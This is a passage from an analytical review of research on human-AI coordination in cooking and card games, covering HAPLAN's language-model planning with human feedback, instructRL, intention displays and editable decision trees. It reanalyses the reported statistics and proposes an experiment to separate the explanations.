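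**Choosing locations.** There are two onion boxes, so the model has to choose one for the left pot. It adds the difference between the row numbers to the difference between the column numbers:

- From (2,1) to the pot at (1,2): |2 − 1| + |1 − 2| = 2
- From (3,1) to the pot at (1,2): |3 − 1| + |1 − 2| = 3

It chooses the box at (2,1), unless the person has told the AI to use only the lower box. It picks plates and serving points the same way. The two plate stacks are both 5 squares from the middle pot, but the worked answer in the prompt uses the one at (4,1) and wrongly describes it as "closer". The mistake is harmless here because either stack would do.

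This calculation ignores counters and the other cook. In Counter Circuit, the walk around the central counter can be much longer than the calculated distance.

The model estimates times by counting the cook's steps. Filling a pot takes three onions, and the cook has to walk to the pot and back for each, so the model multiplies the distance by six. The left pot is 2 steps away, so filling it takes 2 × 6 = 12 steps. For serving, the model adds the distances from the plates to the pot, from the pot to the serving point, and from there back to the plates. Serving takes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 steps for the left pot and 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 for the middle one.

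These are rough estimates. The prompt includes the rule that using an object takes a step, but the formulas leave those steps out. They also count the distance between two tiles, although a cook only has to stand beside each. At the left pot, the two errors happen to cancel. A cook standing at (2,2) can reach both the onion box and the pot just by turning. Each onion takes four actions: turn to the box, pick up the onion, turn to the pot and put it in, so three onions take 12.

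In the last session, the model orders the jobs so that a cook has something useful to do while the soup cooks. In the worked example, one cook has to fill the left pot (12 steps), serve from it (10 steps) and fill the middle pot (18 steps). The soup takes 20 steps to cook. If the cook does the jobs in that order and waits for the soup, they take 60 steps in total. If the cook fills the middle pot during the wait instead, both pots are full by step 30, the first soup is ready at step 32, and the cook has served it by step 42.

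This works for a single cook's list, but the example doesn't cover a soup that one cook starts and the other serves. In the division above, the person fills the middle pot and the AI serves from it. The middle soup is ready after an estimated 38 steps if the person fills that pot first, but not until step 62 if they start with the right-hand pot, using the same onion box. The AI's best order depends on what the person does first, so each list has to be sensible alone and also fit with the other.

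The five steps can also take more than five conversations. The prompts for choosing locations and estimating times each cover one job, and a diagram by Guan and colleagues shows a separate session for each time estimate.

Much of this planning doesn't need a language model. The model is useful for turning a free-form request into a list of jobs and for understanding a restriction such as "only use the lower onions", tasks that ordinary programs do poorly. But once the jobs are clear, the distances, times and waiting periods follow fixed rules that Guan and colleagues wrote into the prompts. A short program could apply them without arithmetic mistakes.

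### The plan for Many Orders

Guan and colleagues print the beginning of a finished plan for Many Orders:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch an onion at (2,1) | Fetch a tomato at (2,5) |
| 2 | Deliver the onion to (1,2) | Deliver the tomato to (1,3) |
| 3 | Fetch a plate at (4,1) | Fetch a plate at (4,5) |
| 4 | Deliver the plate to (1,2) | Deliver the plate to (1,3) |
| 5 | Fetch the onion soup at (1,2) | Fetch the tomato soup at (1,3) |
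| 6 | Deliver the soup to (5,3) | Deliver the soup to (5,3) |

Each cook makes a whole soup. The person works on the left with onions and the left pot, while the AI works on the right with tomatoes and the middle pot. Each fetches their own plate, so neither has to guess who will do it. They share only the floor and the serving point, so they can work at different speeds without disrupting the plan. The rows give the order of each cook's tasks, but the two cooks don't have to reach row 3 at the same time.

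The printed plan seems to be a shortened example. It has one trip for an ingredient before the plate, but every recipe in this kitchen needs three ingredients. It also stops after the sixth row, before either cook has used the right-hand pot. That pot is at a distance of 2 from the tomatoes, while the one the AI uses is at a distance of 3, so the plan's opening may not be the fastest.

### Why each step has its own session

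Guan and colleagues first considered giving the language model all the information at once and asking for a plan. They found that this worked badly in difficult cases and suspected that long prompts and conversation histories led the model to make things up. Starting a new session for each step keeps the prompt short and gives the model one simple problem at a time.

Two earlier techniques break reasoning into steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. In least-to-most prompting, it divides a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. Both keep everything in one conversation, so the model's input at the last step includes all of its earlier work.

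Guan and colleagues compared three versions to test whether separate sessions help. The first solved four sub-problems in a single session. The second solved the same four with nearly the same prompts, but started a new session for each. The third, which they used in their main experiments, divided the work into five sub-problems, again with separate sessions.

The researchers wrote several commands for each of ten ways to share the work in a kitchen with three pots. "Fill 1", for example, means that the AI should put ingredients in pot 1 and leave everything else to the person. They counted how often the final plan matched the request.

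| The AI's jobs | One session | Four sessions | Five sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill 1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Fill 2 and 3 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Fill 1, 2 and 3 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Serve 2 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Serve 1 and 3 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Serve 1, 2 and 3 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill 1, serve 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill 1, serve 1 and 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill 2 and 3, serve 3 | 70% | 80% | 100% |
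| Fill 1, serve 1, 2 and 3 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The final plan was correct 48% of the time with one session, 83% with four and 92% with five, averaged over the ten rows. But the advantage of using more sessions varied widely. A single session did just as well when the AI had to fill pot 1 and serve from it, and its plan was correct 90% of the time in two other cases.

All four zeros come from requests that gave the AI one kind of job at only some of the pots. The model has to identify both restrictions and apply them until the end. In the "Fill 1" case, the single session got the first sub-problem right only 40% of the time and the last one 50%, and never produced a correct final plan.

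An early mistake can still spoil everything after it when the sub-problems are solved in separate sessions. When the AI had to serve from pots 1 and 3, the four-session version solved the first sub-problem 60% of the time and the other three every time, and its final plan was correct 60% of the time. A later session can do its own step correctly and still produce the wrong plan, because it starts from the answer it receives.

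All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests only ten trials per case. If so, the difference between no correct plans and six is unlikely to be luck, because a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time if the two versions were equally good. A gap between six and nine would appear about 30% of the time, so the case for a fifth sub-problem depends on the pattern across several rows. The test measured whether the plan matched the request, not whether following it earned many points.

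Guan and colleagues also tried separate sessions on other kinds of problem with GPT-3.5, a language model of the same generation. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. With 12 words, two sessions gave the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 75% for least-to-most prompting. Another task was to translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. Two sessions gave the right answer 65% of the time and three sessions 90%, compared with 25% for least-to-most prompting.

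The method made little difference on mathematical word problems. On one standard set, using separate sessions gave 75% correct answers, compared with 70% for a plain prompt. On another, it did no better than a plain prompt and slightly worse than chain-of-thought. Dividing the work seems to help most with long, mechanical tasks in which the model can lose its place, such as filling in a table of pots and jobs.

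People designed the split into sub-problems, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. They suggest that an additional session could propose how to divide a new problem, but they did not test this.

### Would a newer model still need the split?

Language models have become much better since 2023, and a current one might handle all of these requests in one session. No one appears to have published a repetition of HAPLAN with a newer model, so the zeros in the table, which come from ChatGPT in 2023, are weak evidence of what current models can do.

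Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *ParaCook*. They asked a single language model to write a complete plan for one to three cooks from the starting state of the kitchen. The cooks could walk through each other, and the game found the shortest path to each destination. GPT-5's plans completed every dish in 65% of cases, ranging from 81% for easy tasks to 45% for hard ones. Other models did worse, and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only 13% of the time, while people succeeded every time.

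When the researchers removed the kitchen and asked only for a schedule of who should do what and when, the best models produced schedules within 1% to 7% of the shortest possible time. The models apparently had more trouble spelling out every action correctly in a particular kitchen than dividing the work. This supports having a language model name the jobs and leaving the details to something else, as HAPLAN does. However, the model in *ParaCook* planned for all the cooks, so it never had to satisfy a person's wishes.

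*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a different task. One model controlled both cooks and chose each action from a picture of the kitchen, with no plan written beforehand. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 35% of orders, compared with 21% for a hand-written program that was given the exact location of everything.

Jiao and colleagues also cut the written instructions from about 3,600 words to 440, removing the strategy advice, the equipment descriptions and information about what the other cook was doing. GPT-6 Astra then completed 21 of 80 orders instead of 31, while three of the other four models did about as well as before. Each kitchen was run only once, so the drop could be due to chance, but it could also mean that even a current model benefits from instructions as detailed as Guan and colleagues' prompts.

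### From written tasks to moves

A person can read "Fetch an onion at (2,1)" and do it. The AI needs a policy that turns the same words into steps, turns and uses of "interact". HAPLAN has two such low-level skills. "Fetch" takes an item from a place, and "deliver" takes an item to a place. Serving one soup uses both of them twice:

1. Fetch a plate from the stack.
2. Deliver the plate to the pot.
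3. Fetch the soup from the pot.
4. Deliver the soup to the serving point.

Guan and colleagues trained the skills by behaviour cloning from about 50 human demonstrations each. The policy receives the coordinates in the instruction and the current state of the kitchen, so one "fetch" skill can handle every onion box and plate stack.

While people recorded the demonstrations, their partner, a second cook, moved at random. This put the partner in many places, including awkward ones, so that the skills would not depend on the partner standing where a sensible cook would. This resembles Gessler and colleagues' use of extra starting positions, though a wandering cook does not block others the way a busy person does.

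The researchers also made extra training examples by changing details that should not matter. For example, if a person had fetched a plate while the pot was empty, the researchers added a copy of the recording in which the pot contained ingredients. The correct moves were the same, so the copy trained the skill to ignore the pot's contents when fetching a plate.

HAPLAN therefore uses human data but has no model of human teamwork. Guan and colleagues say their setting has no data on people or AI agents coordinating, and demonstrations beside a random partner are consistent with that. But they compare HAPLAN's scores with those of three methods that need no recordings even for movement: Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and hidden-utility self-play.

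HAPLAN does not have to train a policy for coordinating with partners. The division of labour comes from the person's request and the rules in the prompts, and it can change as soon as the person asks for something else. A new game would still need new prompts. It would also need new demonstrations if "fetch" and "deliver" did not cover everything a player has to do.

The skills do not help the AI decide what to do if the person ignores the plan. If the person forgets to fill the middle pot, the AI's next task is still "fetch the soup at (1,3)", and neither skill includes a rule for taking over the job the person missed.

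### Steering training with an instruction

A language model can also help a person and an AI agree on a strategy without writing a list of tasks. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) uses a language model to influence which strategy an agent learns. Hu had earlier led the work on Other-Play, which trains agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the newer method, instructRL, someone chooses a convention and describes it in a sentence or two, and the agent learns to play that way.

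Hu and Sadigh use a game for two players, Alice and Bob, to explain the problem. Five numbered balls lie on a table. Some are worth 1 point and the rest are worth -1 point, but only Alice can see which. On each turn, she calls out a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table and is worth -1 point from then on.

The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball whose number Alice calls and stop when she repeats a number. But Bob could just as well learn to take ball 3 when Alice calls 5, as long as Alice learned the same code. Ordinary training can produce any such code, and a person in Alice's place could not tell which one Bob had learned.

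To guide the training, Hu and Sadigh gave a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and the number Alice had called. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each of Bob's possible actions. These probabilities, p_LLM, form a prior, a starting preference that experience can override.

During training, the agent also learns a value Q(h, a) for each action a, given h, what it has observed so far. This value estimates how many points will follow from the action. Instead of choosing the action with the highest Q, the agent chooses the one that maximizes

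Q(h, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | h, instruction)

Here λ sets how much weight the instruction gets. After each action, the agent moves its estimate of Q towards

r + γ Q(h′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, h′ is what it has observed by the next turn, a′ is the action it would choose then by the same rule, and γ reduces the weight of later points. Apart from exploration, when the agent tries random actions, this is ordinary Q-learning with an added preference for following the instruction.

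Suppose two actions are both worth 1 point, but the language model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With λ at 0.25, as in the ball game, the instruction gives the more likely action an advantage of about 0.35 points, so the agent chooses it. If the other action were worth 1.5 points, the agent would choose that one instead. The instruction can therefore guide the agent's choice among roughly equal strategies without forcing it to choose a much worse one.

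In the ball game, all ten training runs with the instruction reached the natural solution. The language model could not have played the game alone because it could not work out when Bob should stop, which the agent learned from the points.

Hu and Sadigh also describe a version for PPO, another common training method. It maximizes

E[R] − λ KL(π ‖ p_LLM)

where R is the total score and KL measures how far the agent's policy π departs from the language model's preferences.

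### Two ways to play Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh then tried the method on Hanabi. Experienced players often use hints about colour to mean "play this card" and hints about number to mean "save this card". The opposite arrangement would work just as well. The researchers wrote an instruction for each arrangement and trained agents to follow one or the other.

The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 to supply the preferences. For each combination of the partner's last action and a possible response, they asked it whether the agent should respond that way. The prior favoured each action for which "yes" was more likely than "no", adding 0.15 points to it in the agent's choice at the start of training. The researchers halved this bonus at regular intervals, so the instruction mostly influenced which strategy the agent adopted early on, and the details then depended on the score.

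The agents started learning from an existing Hanabi agent that played only cards it knew to be safe and used no special conventions. The instructions lowered their scores only slightly. When playing with copies of themselves, Q-learning agents averaged 23.96 points without an instruction, 23.78 with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the number instruction.

Ten people then each played one game with an ordinary Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. If a team played three cards wrongly, the game ended with a score of zero.

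| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in the games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

People who had not read the description of the agent's strategy scored no better with the agent trained to follow it than with the ordinary agent. When they knew the instruction, their average more than doubled, mainly because they stopped losing games. Pairs who avoided losing scored about the same in all three conditions, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

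An AI might be easier to work with because it behaves in a more human way or because its partner knows what it is going to do. The second explanation fits the results of this small experiment much better, since the same two instructed agents took part in both conditions. But the participants read instructions that the researchers had written, so the experiment did not test how well the method would work with strategies that people made up themselves.

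The method tolerated mistakes by the language model. With a shorter instruction, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer to about 3% of the questions, mostly by saying to play a card after the wrong kind of hint. When agents trained on these answers played with agents trained on the longer instruction, they scored almost as well as pairs in which both agents were trained on the longer instruction. When Hu and Sadigh reversed answers at random, the agents could cope with 10% to 15% of them being wrong. HAPLAN lacks this tolerance, because if the plan names the wrong pot, the AI goes to that pot unless the person notices.

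With HAPLAN, a person can change the plan without retraining the AI, whereas an instructRL agent learns its strategy before it meets a partner. Hu and Sadigh tried adding the language model's preferences to a trained agent, without further training, to see if it could adapt to a partner who followed a known instruction. This made the agent worse at playing with copies of itself and hardly improved its scores with the new partner.

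## Tests with scripted partners and people, and what human feedback added

A plan can match a person's request and still lead to a low score, so Guan and colleagues also tested HAPLAN in the game, first with scripted partners and then with 12 volunteers. They compared it with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and hidden-utility self-play.

### Scripted partners

The partners in the first test are hand-written scripts from Yu and colleagues. Guan and colleagues call them "human proxy models", but nobody fitted them to human play. The table gives the average points each agent earned with them.

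| Kitchen | What the script does | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Hidden utility | HAPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | Loads onions | 104 | 134 | 135 | 140 |
| Counter Circuit | Serves | 87 | 83 | 96 | 104 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Loads onions and serves, pot 1 | 233 | 256 | 283 | 261 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Serves, pot 2 | 215 | 250 | 258 | 268 |
| Soup Coordination | Loads onions and serves | 199 | 105 | 199 | 219 |
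| Soup Coordination | Loads tomatoes and serves | 44 | 193 | 128 | 221 |
| Distant Tomato | Loads tomatoes | 39 | 28 | 149 | 210 |
| Distant Tomato | Loads tomatoes and serves | 176 | 180 | 198 | 251 |
| Many Orders | Loads tomatoes | 141 | 170 | 249 | 256 |
| Many Orders | Serves | 194 | 176 | 208 | 241 |

HAPLAN scored highest in nine of the ten pairings. Its largest lead was in Distant Tomato, with a partner that only puts tomatoes into pots. HAPLAN averaged 210 points there, and the second-best agent, the hidden-utility agent, averaged 149. The hidden-utility agent seems to have coped with the tomatoes in only some games, since its standard deviation was 68 points, compared with 15 for HAPLAN. Fictitious Co-Play scored only 39, presumably because it kept adding onions to the tomatoes.

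HAPLAN's one loss was in Asymmetric Advantages, where it earned 261 points to the hidden-utility agent's 283 with a scripted partner that loads and serves from the same pot. Such a partner leaves little to agree on, so the score may depend mostly on how fast the agent can run the other pot. HAPLAN's AI learned its movements by copying people, while the other agents practised whole games for points, which may have made them faster.

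Four of HAPLAN's leads are 10 points or less, at most half the value of one soup. Two of these, the 5 points with the onion script in Counter Circuit and the 8 with the tomato script in Many Orders, could easily be luck because scores in those pairings varied widely from game to game. Most of the averages are consistent with about 32 games per pairing. If each pairing played that many, the lead of 61 points and the loss of 22 are both very unlikely to be luck.

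HAPLAN also had an advantage in this test. Its prompts have a place for the partner's preference, so the AI can know from the start that its partner will only load tomatoes, while the other agents have to discover this during the game. A script can't type a request, so the researchers have to supply the preference. People can often say what they prefer, so it is reasonable for a method to use this information, but the test mostly measures how much it helps an AI to be told about its partner. A fairer comparison would give the trained agents the same information, for example by selecting for each script an agent that had practised with that kind of partner.

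A scripted partner can't read or respond to the plan, so HAPLAN's leads in this test must come from the AI choosing jobs that suited its partner. People can use the plan, but they also need it less, because they can adapt to an AI that knows nothing about them.

### Twelve volunteers

The 12 volunteers had little experience with Overcooked-AI. In each kitchen they tested, they played three rounds with the same agent. Before each round with HAPLAN, they could talk to the AI about how to share the work, but with the other agents they started the next round without any discussion.

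Each cell below gives the average points in the first, second and third rounds. The last row is the average of the five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Hidden utility | HAPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 120, 138, 136 | 140, 154, 158 | 140, 154, 160 | 138, 160, 168 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 336, 350, 350 | 346, 350, 368 | 350, 362, 368 | 338, 360, 384 |
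| Soup Coordination | 192, 194, 198 | 184, 186, 196 | 184, 196, 198 | 192, 204, 214 |
| Distant Tomato | 314, 338, 336 | 310, 332, 340 | 330, 348, 352 | 324, 356, 370 |
| Many Orders | 329, 340, 349 | 318, 342, 350 | 340, 372, 376 | 349, 382, 414 |
| Average | 258, 272, 274 | 260, 273, 282 | 269, 286, 291 | 268, 292, 310 |

In the first round, HAPLAN led only in Many Orders. It was level with Fictitious Co-Play in Soup Coordination and behind the best alternative in the other three kitchens. It led in four kitchens in the second round and in all five in the third. Guan and colleagues write that HAPLAN had the highest score in Asymmetric Advantages from the second round on, but in their table it was two points behind the hidden-utility agent in that round.

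Distant Tomato shows how people differ from scripted partners. HAPLAN beat the hidden-utility agent by 61 points when the scripted partner would only load tomatoes, but trailed it by 6 points in the first round with people. A volunteer who wants points can make onion soup instead, and then an agent that expects onions does no harm.

### Checking the 15% claim

In the abstract of their 2023 paper and again in the 2024 workshop version, Guan and colleagues claim an average improvement of 15% over the state of the art in tests with real people. The scores in the table do not support that figure.

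In the third round, the hidden-utility agent was the best or joint best of the three alternatives to HAPLAN in every kitchen. HAPLAN outscored it by 5.0% in Counter Circuit, 4.3% in Asymmetric Advantages, 8.1% in Soup Coordination, 5.1% in Distant Tomato and 10.1% in Many Orders, or about 6.5% on average. HAPLAN's average lead over the same agent was 2.5% in the second round and only about 0.1% in the first.

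HAPLAN's lead over Fictitious Co-Play, the weakest of the three alternatives overall, averages about 14% in the third round, which is close to the 15% figure. HAPLAN's own scores also rose by about 16% from the first round to the third, but that doesn't compare it with the alternatives. Guan and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 15%.

### What 12 people can establish

Even the smaller lead is uncertain. The table below gives the third-round averages and standard deviations for HAPLAN and the hidden-utility agent. The standard deviations measure how much individual games varied.

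| Kitchen | Hidden utility | HAPLAN | HAPLAN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 160 ± 13 | 168 ± 13 | 8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 368 ± 27 | 384 ± 22 | 16 |
| Soup Coordination | 198 ± 11 | 214 ± 16 | 16 |
| Distant Tomato | 352 ± 26 | 370 ± 22 | 18 |
| Many Orders | 376 ± 33 | 414 ± 57 | 38 |

The averages and spreads are consistent with ten games per cell. If those games were independent, only the lead in Soup Coordination would be statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The largest lead, in Many Orders, also has the widest spread, so a few very good games may account for much of it.

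HAPLAN's lead in all five kitchens is still encouraging, but the same small group of people supplied all the scores, so the five results are not independent. If several volunteers happened to be good at giving instructions, HAPLAN would benefit in every kitchen.

Ten games per cell also means that not all 12 volunteers played every combination of agent and kitchen. Guan and colleagues don't report who played with which agent, or in what order. This matters because someone who has played Counter Circuit with one agent already knows the kitchen when they start with the next. Researchers usually randomize the order, as in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), where each participant played one game with each of three agents. If the same volunteers played with both HAPLAN and the hidden-utility agent, comparing each person's two scores would also be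 more precise than comparing the group averages.

The volunteer test is therefore reasonable evidence that some beginners came to do better with HAPLAN over three rounds, but it is too small to show how large the advantage would be for people in general.

### The feedback loop

HAPLAN's advantage grew over the rounds. Between the first and third rounds, people gained an average of 42 points with HAPLAN, 22 with the hidden-utility agent, 23 with the maximum-entropy agent and 16 with Fictitious Co-Play. The last three figures roughly show how much people gain from practice alone. The obvious explanation for the rest of the gain with HAPLAN is the feedback that people could give it.

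Before a round starts, the person reads the plan and either accepts it or objects. An objection becomes part of the prompt for ChatGPT's first session, and the later sessions write a new plan from the beginning rather than editing the old one. Correcting one detail can therefore change other parts of the plan, including parts the person liked.

Guan and colleagues show the exchange that followed the request to "join me in making onion soup", described earlier. The first plan had the AI take onions from (5,5), load the kitchen's only pot at (3,6) and serve the soup, with "None" listed for the person. The person replied that the AI should only load onions and not use the lower onion box. The new plan had the AI take onions from (1,7) and the person fetch a plate from (1,4), collect the soup and serve it at (3,1).

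HAPLAN's distance formula puts both onion boxes three squares from the pot, so it gave no basis for choosing between them, but the person preferred one. A person who can see the kitchen may notice a counter in the way or want to keep an area clear for themselves, and the formula accounts for neither.

An objection like this can correct a mistake by the language model or add something the person failed to mention. Correcting mistakes may be the smaller benefit when the request is clear. In the test of written requests described earlier, HAPLAN's five-session version produced a correct plan 92% of the time without any feedback. But the request to "join me" was vague, and even a perfectly accurate model could not have determined from it which jobs the person wanted.

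People can also change their minds after a round. One volunteer in Asymmetric Advantages started by giving each cook a pot, with the AI at the bottom and the volunteer at the top. The volunteer then noticed that serving was quick and loading was slow from their side of the kitchen, while the opposite was true for the AI, so they told the AI to load the onions and served the soup themselves. Later, the volunteer made the refinement described earlier, adding an onion to the pot before fetching a plate.

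ChatGPT's first plan followed the volunteer's request, but the volunteer had asked for a poor division of labour and only found that out by playing a round. This is the clearest example of feedback improving a plan, though it is a single case that Guan and colleagues chose as an illustration. They also ran five rounds in this kitchen, and scores rose fastest with HAPLAN.

In Many Orders, people tended to think that keeping all three pots busy was essential, and they could tell the AI so. The average score there was 414 in the third round, 38 points above the best alternative. An agent trained to score points could also learn to use the third pot, but if it hasn't, its partner has no way to suggest it.

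### Did the AI do what people wanted?

In Many Orders, Guan and colleagues also compared what people intended with what happened. At the start, each person stated which jobs they wanted to do and which they wanted the AI to do. The researchers made pie charts of these intended jobs and of the jobs each cook actually did, with a slice for each combination of job and pot, such as putting onions into the left pot.

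The charts for HAPLAN looked most like the intended ones. Guan and colleagues describe this as better "value alignment", but they do not define a measure of how similar two charts are. A simple measure would add up the absolute differences between the intended and actual shares of each job and divide by two. If a person wanted the AI to spend all its time loading, but it spent 70% of its time loading and 30% serving, the mismatch would be 30%.

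The comparison also favors HAPLAN, because the other agents never received the person's intentions. It is still a useful check that the AI followed its list and did what the person requested. But following a request doesn't guarantee a good score, as the volunteer who began with one pot each found. The match would even get worse if a person changed their mind halfway through a good round.

### Four things that changed at once

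Guan and colleagues never tested HAPLAN with people without the review step, so its scores can't show how much feedback added. The comparison with the other agents can't show it either, because only HAPLAN's partners could talk before each round. That conversation changed several things together:

- **The AI's jobs.** It did what the person had asked for.
- **The person's knowledge.** They had read what the AI was going to do.
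- **Time to think.** They had to consider how to share the work before they started.
- **Revision.** They could change the plan after seeing how the last round went.

The agents had also learned to move in different ways, so their cooking speeds may have differed even with identical roles.

In the first round, HAPLAN's partners had already made a request, read a plan and had time to think, yet their average score was 268, compared with 269 for the hidden-utility agent. HAPLAN's advantage appeared only after they had played a round and could revise the plan. This pattern fits revision better than the other three explanations.

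It does not rule them out, though. HAPLAN's AI may cook more slowly, so the conversation could have helped from the start, but only enough to offset the lost speed. Beginners may also have been too busy learning the controls in the first round to use a plan.

### Knowing what the AI will do

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the effect of showing people an agent's predicted actions, without any conversation. They recorded the agent's games with a copy of itself and with partners of different skill levels, then used the recordings to train a separate neural network to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten time steps. During play, the screen showed these predictions as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor, and the agent itself was left unchanged.

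The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Everyone played in five kitchens with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. In four of the kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the real predictions than with none. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having arrows on the screen. People who saw the real predictions also said they could better anticipate what the AI would do.

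With human partners, only 60% to 87% of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent, but knowing roughly where the AI was going was apparently enough.

The fifth kitchen, Clear Division, has an obvious division of work in which one cook loads the pots and the other serves, and their paths hardly cross. Most pairs found this split without help, and the predictions made no difference. This suggests that the predictions help only when there is uncertainty.

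These results support the idea that people do better when they know an AI's intentions, but only intentions for the next moment were tested. At five steps a second, three actions take 0.6 seconds. Seeing that far ahead is enough to avoid walking into a partner and may show which pot the partner is heading for. A written plan covers who will load and who will serve for the whole round.

The difference matters because in three of HAPLAN's five layouts (Asymmetric Advantages, Soup Coordination and Distant Tomato), the two cooks have separate kitchens and can't block each other. HAPLAN still led by 16 to 18 points in all three by the last round. If knowing the AI's plan helped there, it must have done so by helping people choose their jobs.

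Further support comes from Hu and Sadigh's experiment with Hanabi, where people scored far better with agents trained to follow an instruction when they had read the instruction themselves. The ten players gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7 to the statement that the instruction helped them work with the agent. However, misreading a partner can end a game of Hanabi, while in Overcooked-AI a person can learn their partner's role, such as loading onions, by watching it.

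### Changing what the AI will do

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating knowledge from control. Its AI followed a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that lead to an action. One branch might test whether the AI is holding an onion and end in "place ingredient on counter". Some branches ended in several possible actions, each with a probability.

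The researchers assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

| Group | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editing | The person could change the tree |
| Retraining | The AI practised for five minutes using the person's recent play, and the person saw the new tree |
| Viewing | The person saw the tree but could not change it |
| Hidden tree | The person saw nothing, and the AI was the same as in the viewing group |
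| Fictitious Co-Play | The person saw nothing, and the AI was a neural network |

In a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, the cooks can work alone or pass each other ingredients to make more valuable mixed soups. The editing group scored higher there than the viewing group, which did no better than the people who never saw the tree. Scores rose significantly over the four rounds in the editing and retraining groups, the only two in which the AI changed.

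This looks like good evidence that revision helps and that knowledge alone doesn't. But with ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from viewing the tree. The original trees were also simple, with only two or three possible endings, so people may have learned as much by playing with the AI as by reading its tree. Because some endings were random, even a person who understood the tree perfectly couldn't always tell what the AI would do next.

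In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass items over a counter, the editing group did not do significantly better than the other three groups with decision trees, and Fictitious Co-Play beat all four. In Optional Collaboration, Fictitious Co-Play also beat the three groups that couldn't edit, but its lead over the editing group was not significant.

The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play was uneven from the start, because in Optional Collaboration the tree averaged 171 points with its training partner and the neural network averaged 295. Some of the benefit of editing may therefore have come from repairing a weak cook rather than from agreeing on roles. Neither approach came near the 408 points that two hand-written cooks earned by sharing ingredients.

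People in the editing group could take as long as they liked, so Paleja and colleagues did not separate the effect of revising from the effect of having time to think. In Optional Collaboration, participants who knew decision trees well improved more than the others, and ratings of the editing screen varied widely. Requests in ordinary language would probably suit more people, which is a practical argument for HAPLAN even if a tree allows finer control.

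### Being able to talk is not enough

Being able to send messages does not by itself help a team. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people play a burger-making game with an AI agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. Depending on the group, both partners, only the person, only the AI, or neither could send messages during the game.

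The groups that could not send messages scored highest, and the groups with two-way messages scored lowest. With the version of the agent that tried to infer its partner's intentions, participants' best scores averaged 181 points without messages and 165 with two-way messages. Participants sent messages by clicking buttons with the mouse while controlling their cook with the keyboard, and most said that communicating added to their workload. The vast majority of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game.

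HAPLAN avoids this problem by putting the conversation before the round, when players aren't under time pressure. The timing of a conversation may therefore matter as much as its content. We also can't judge the value of a pause for planning from results on chat during play.

The evidence best supports revision as the reason for HAPLAN's late lead. Revision fits the order in which the scores changed, the volunteer's change of roles, and the difference between editing and viewing a tree. Knowing the AI's plan probably helps too, especially where cooks can get in each other's way. A pause to think might also explain part of any of these results, but no experiment here has measured its effect.

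### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The easiest first step would be to have people write down how they intend to share the work before each round with the hidden-utility agent, which would ignore what they wrote. If their scores then rose as quickly as HAPLAN's, the language model's plan would have added little beyond making people think.

A fuller experiment would use HAPLAN's AI for everyone, so that its cooking skills stayed the same. It would need five groups:

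| Group | Pause before each round | Who wrote the AI's plan | Does the person see it? | When can the person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | No | Another participant | No | Never |
| Pause only | Yes | Another participant | No | Never |
| Plan shown | Yes | Another participant | Yes | Never |
| One request | Yes | The person | Yes | Before the first round |
| Full HAPLAN | Yes | The person | Yes | Before every round |

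The full HAPLAN group would play first. Each person in the first three groups would then play with an AI that followed, round by round, the plans one member of the full HAPLAN group had made. These people would benefit from that member's revisions without making any themselves, so the AI's plans would be as good as those in the full HAPLAN group.

All the pauses should be equally long, and everyone who has one should write down how they would like to share the work. Comparing "no pause" with "pause only" would then measure the value of thinking ahead, and comparing "pause only" with "plan shown" would measure the value of knowing the plan. Any advantage of full HAPLAN over "plan shown" would come from a plan that suits the person's wishes, and any advantage over "one request" would come from revising the plan after playing.

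Each person should take part in only one group, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because people can't forget a plan they have read. They could still play several kitchens in random order. Including both Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit would show whether knowing the plan matters more when the cooks share floor space.

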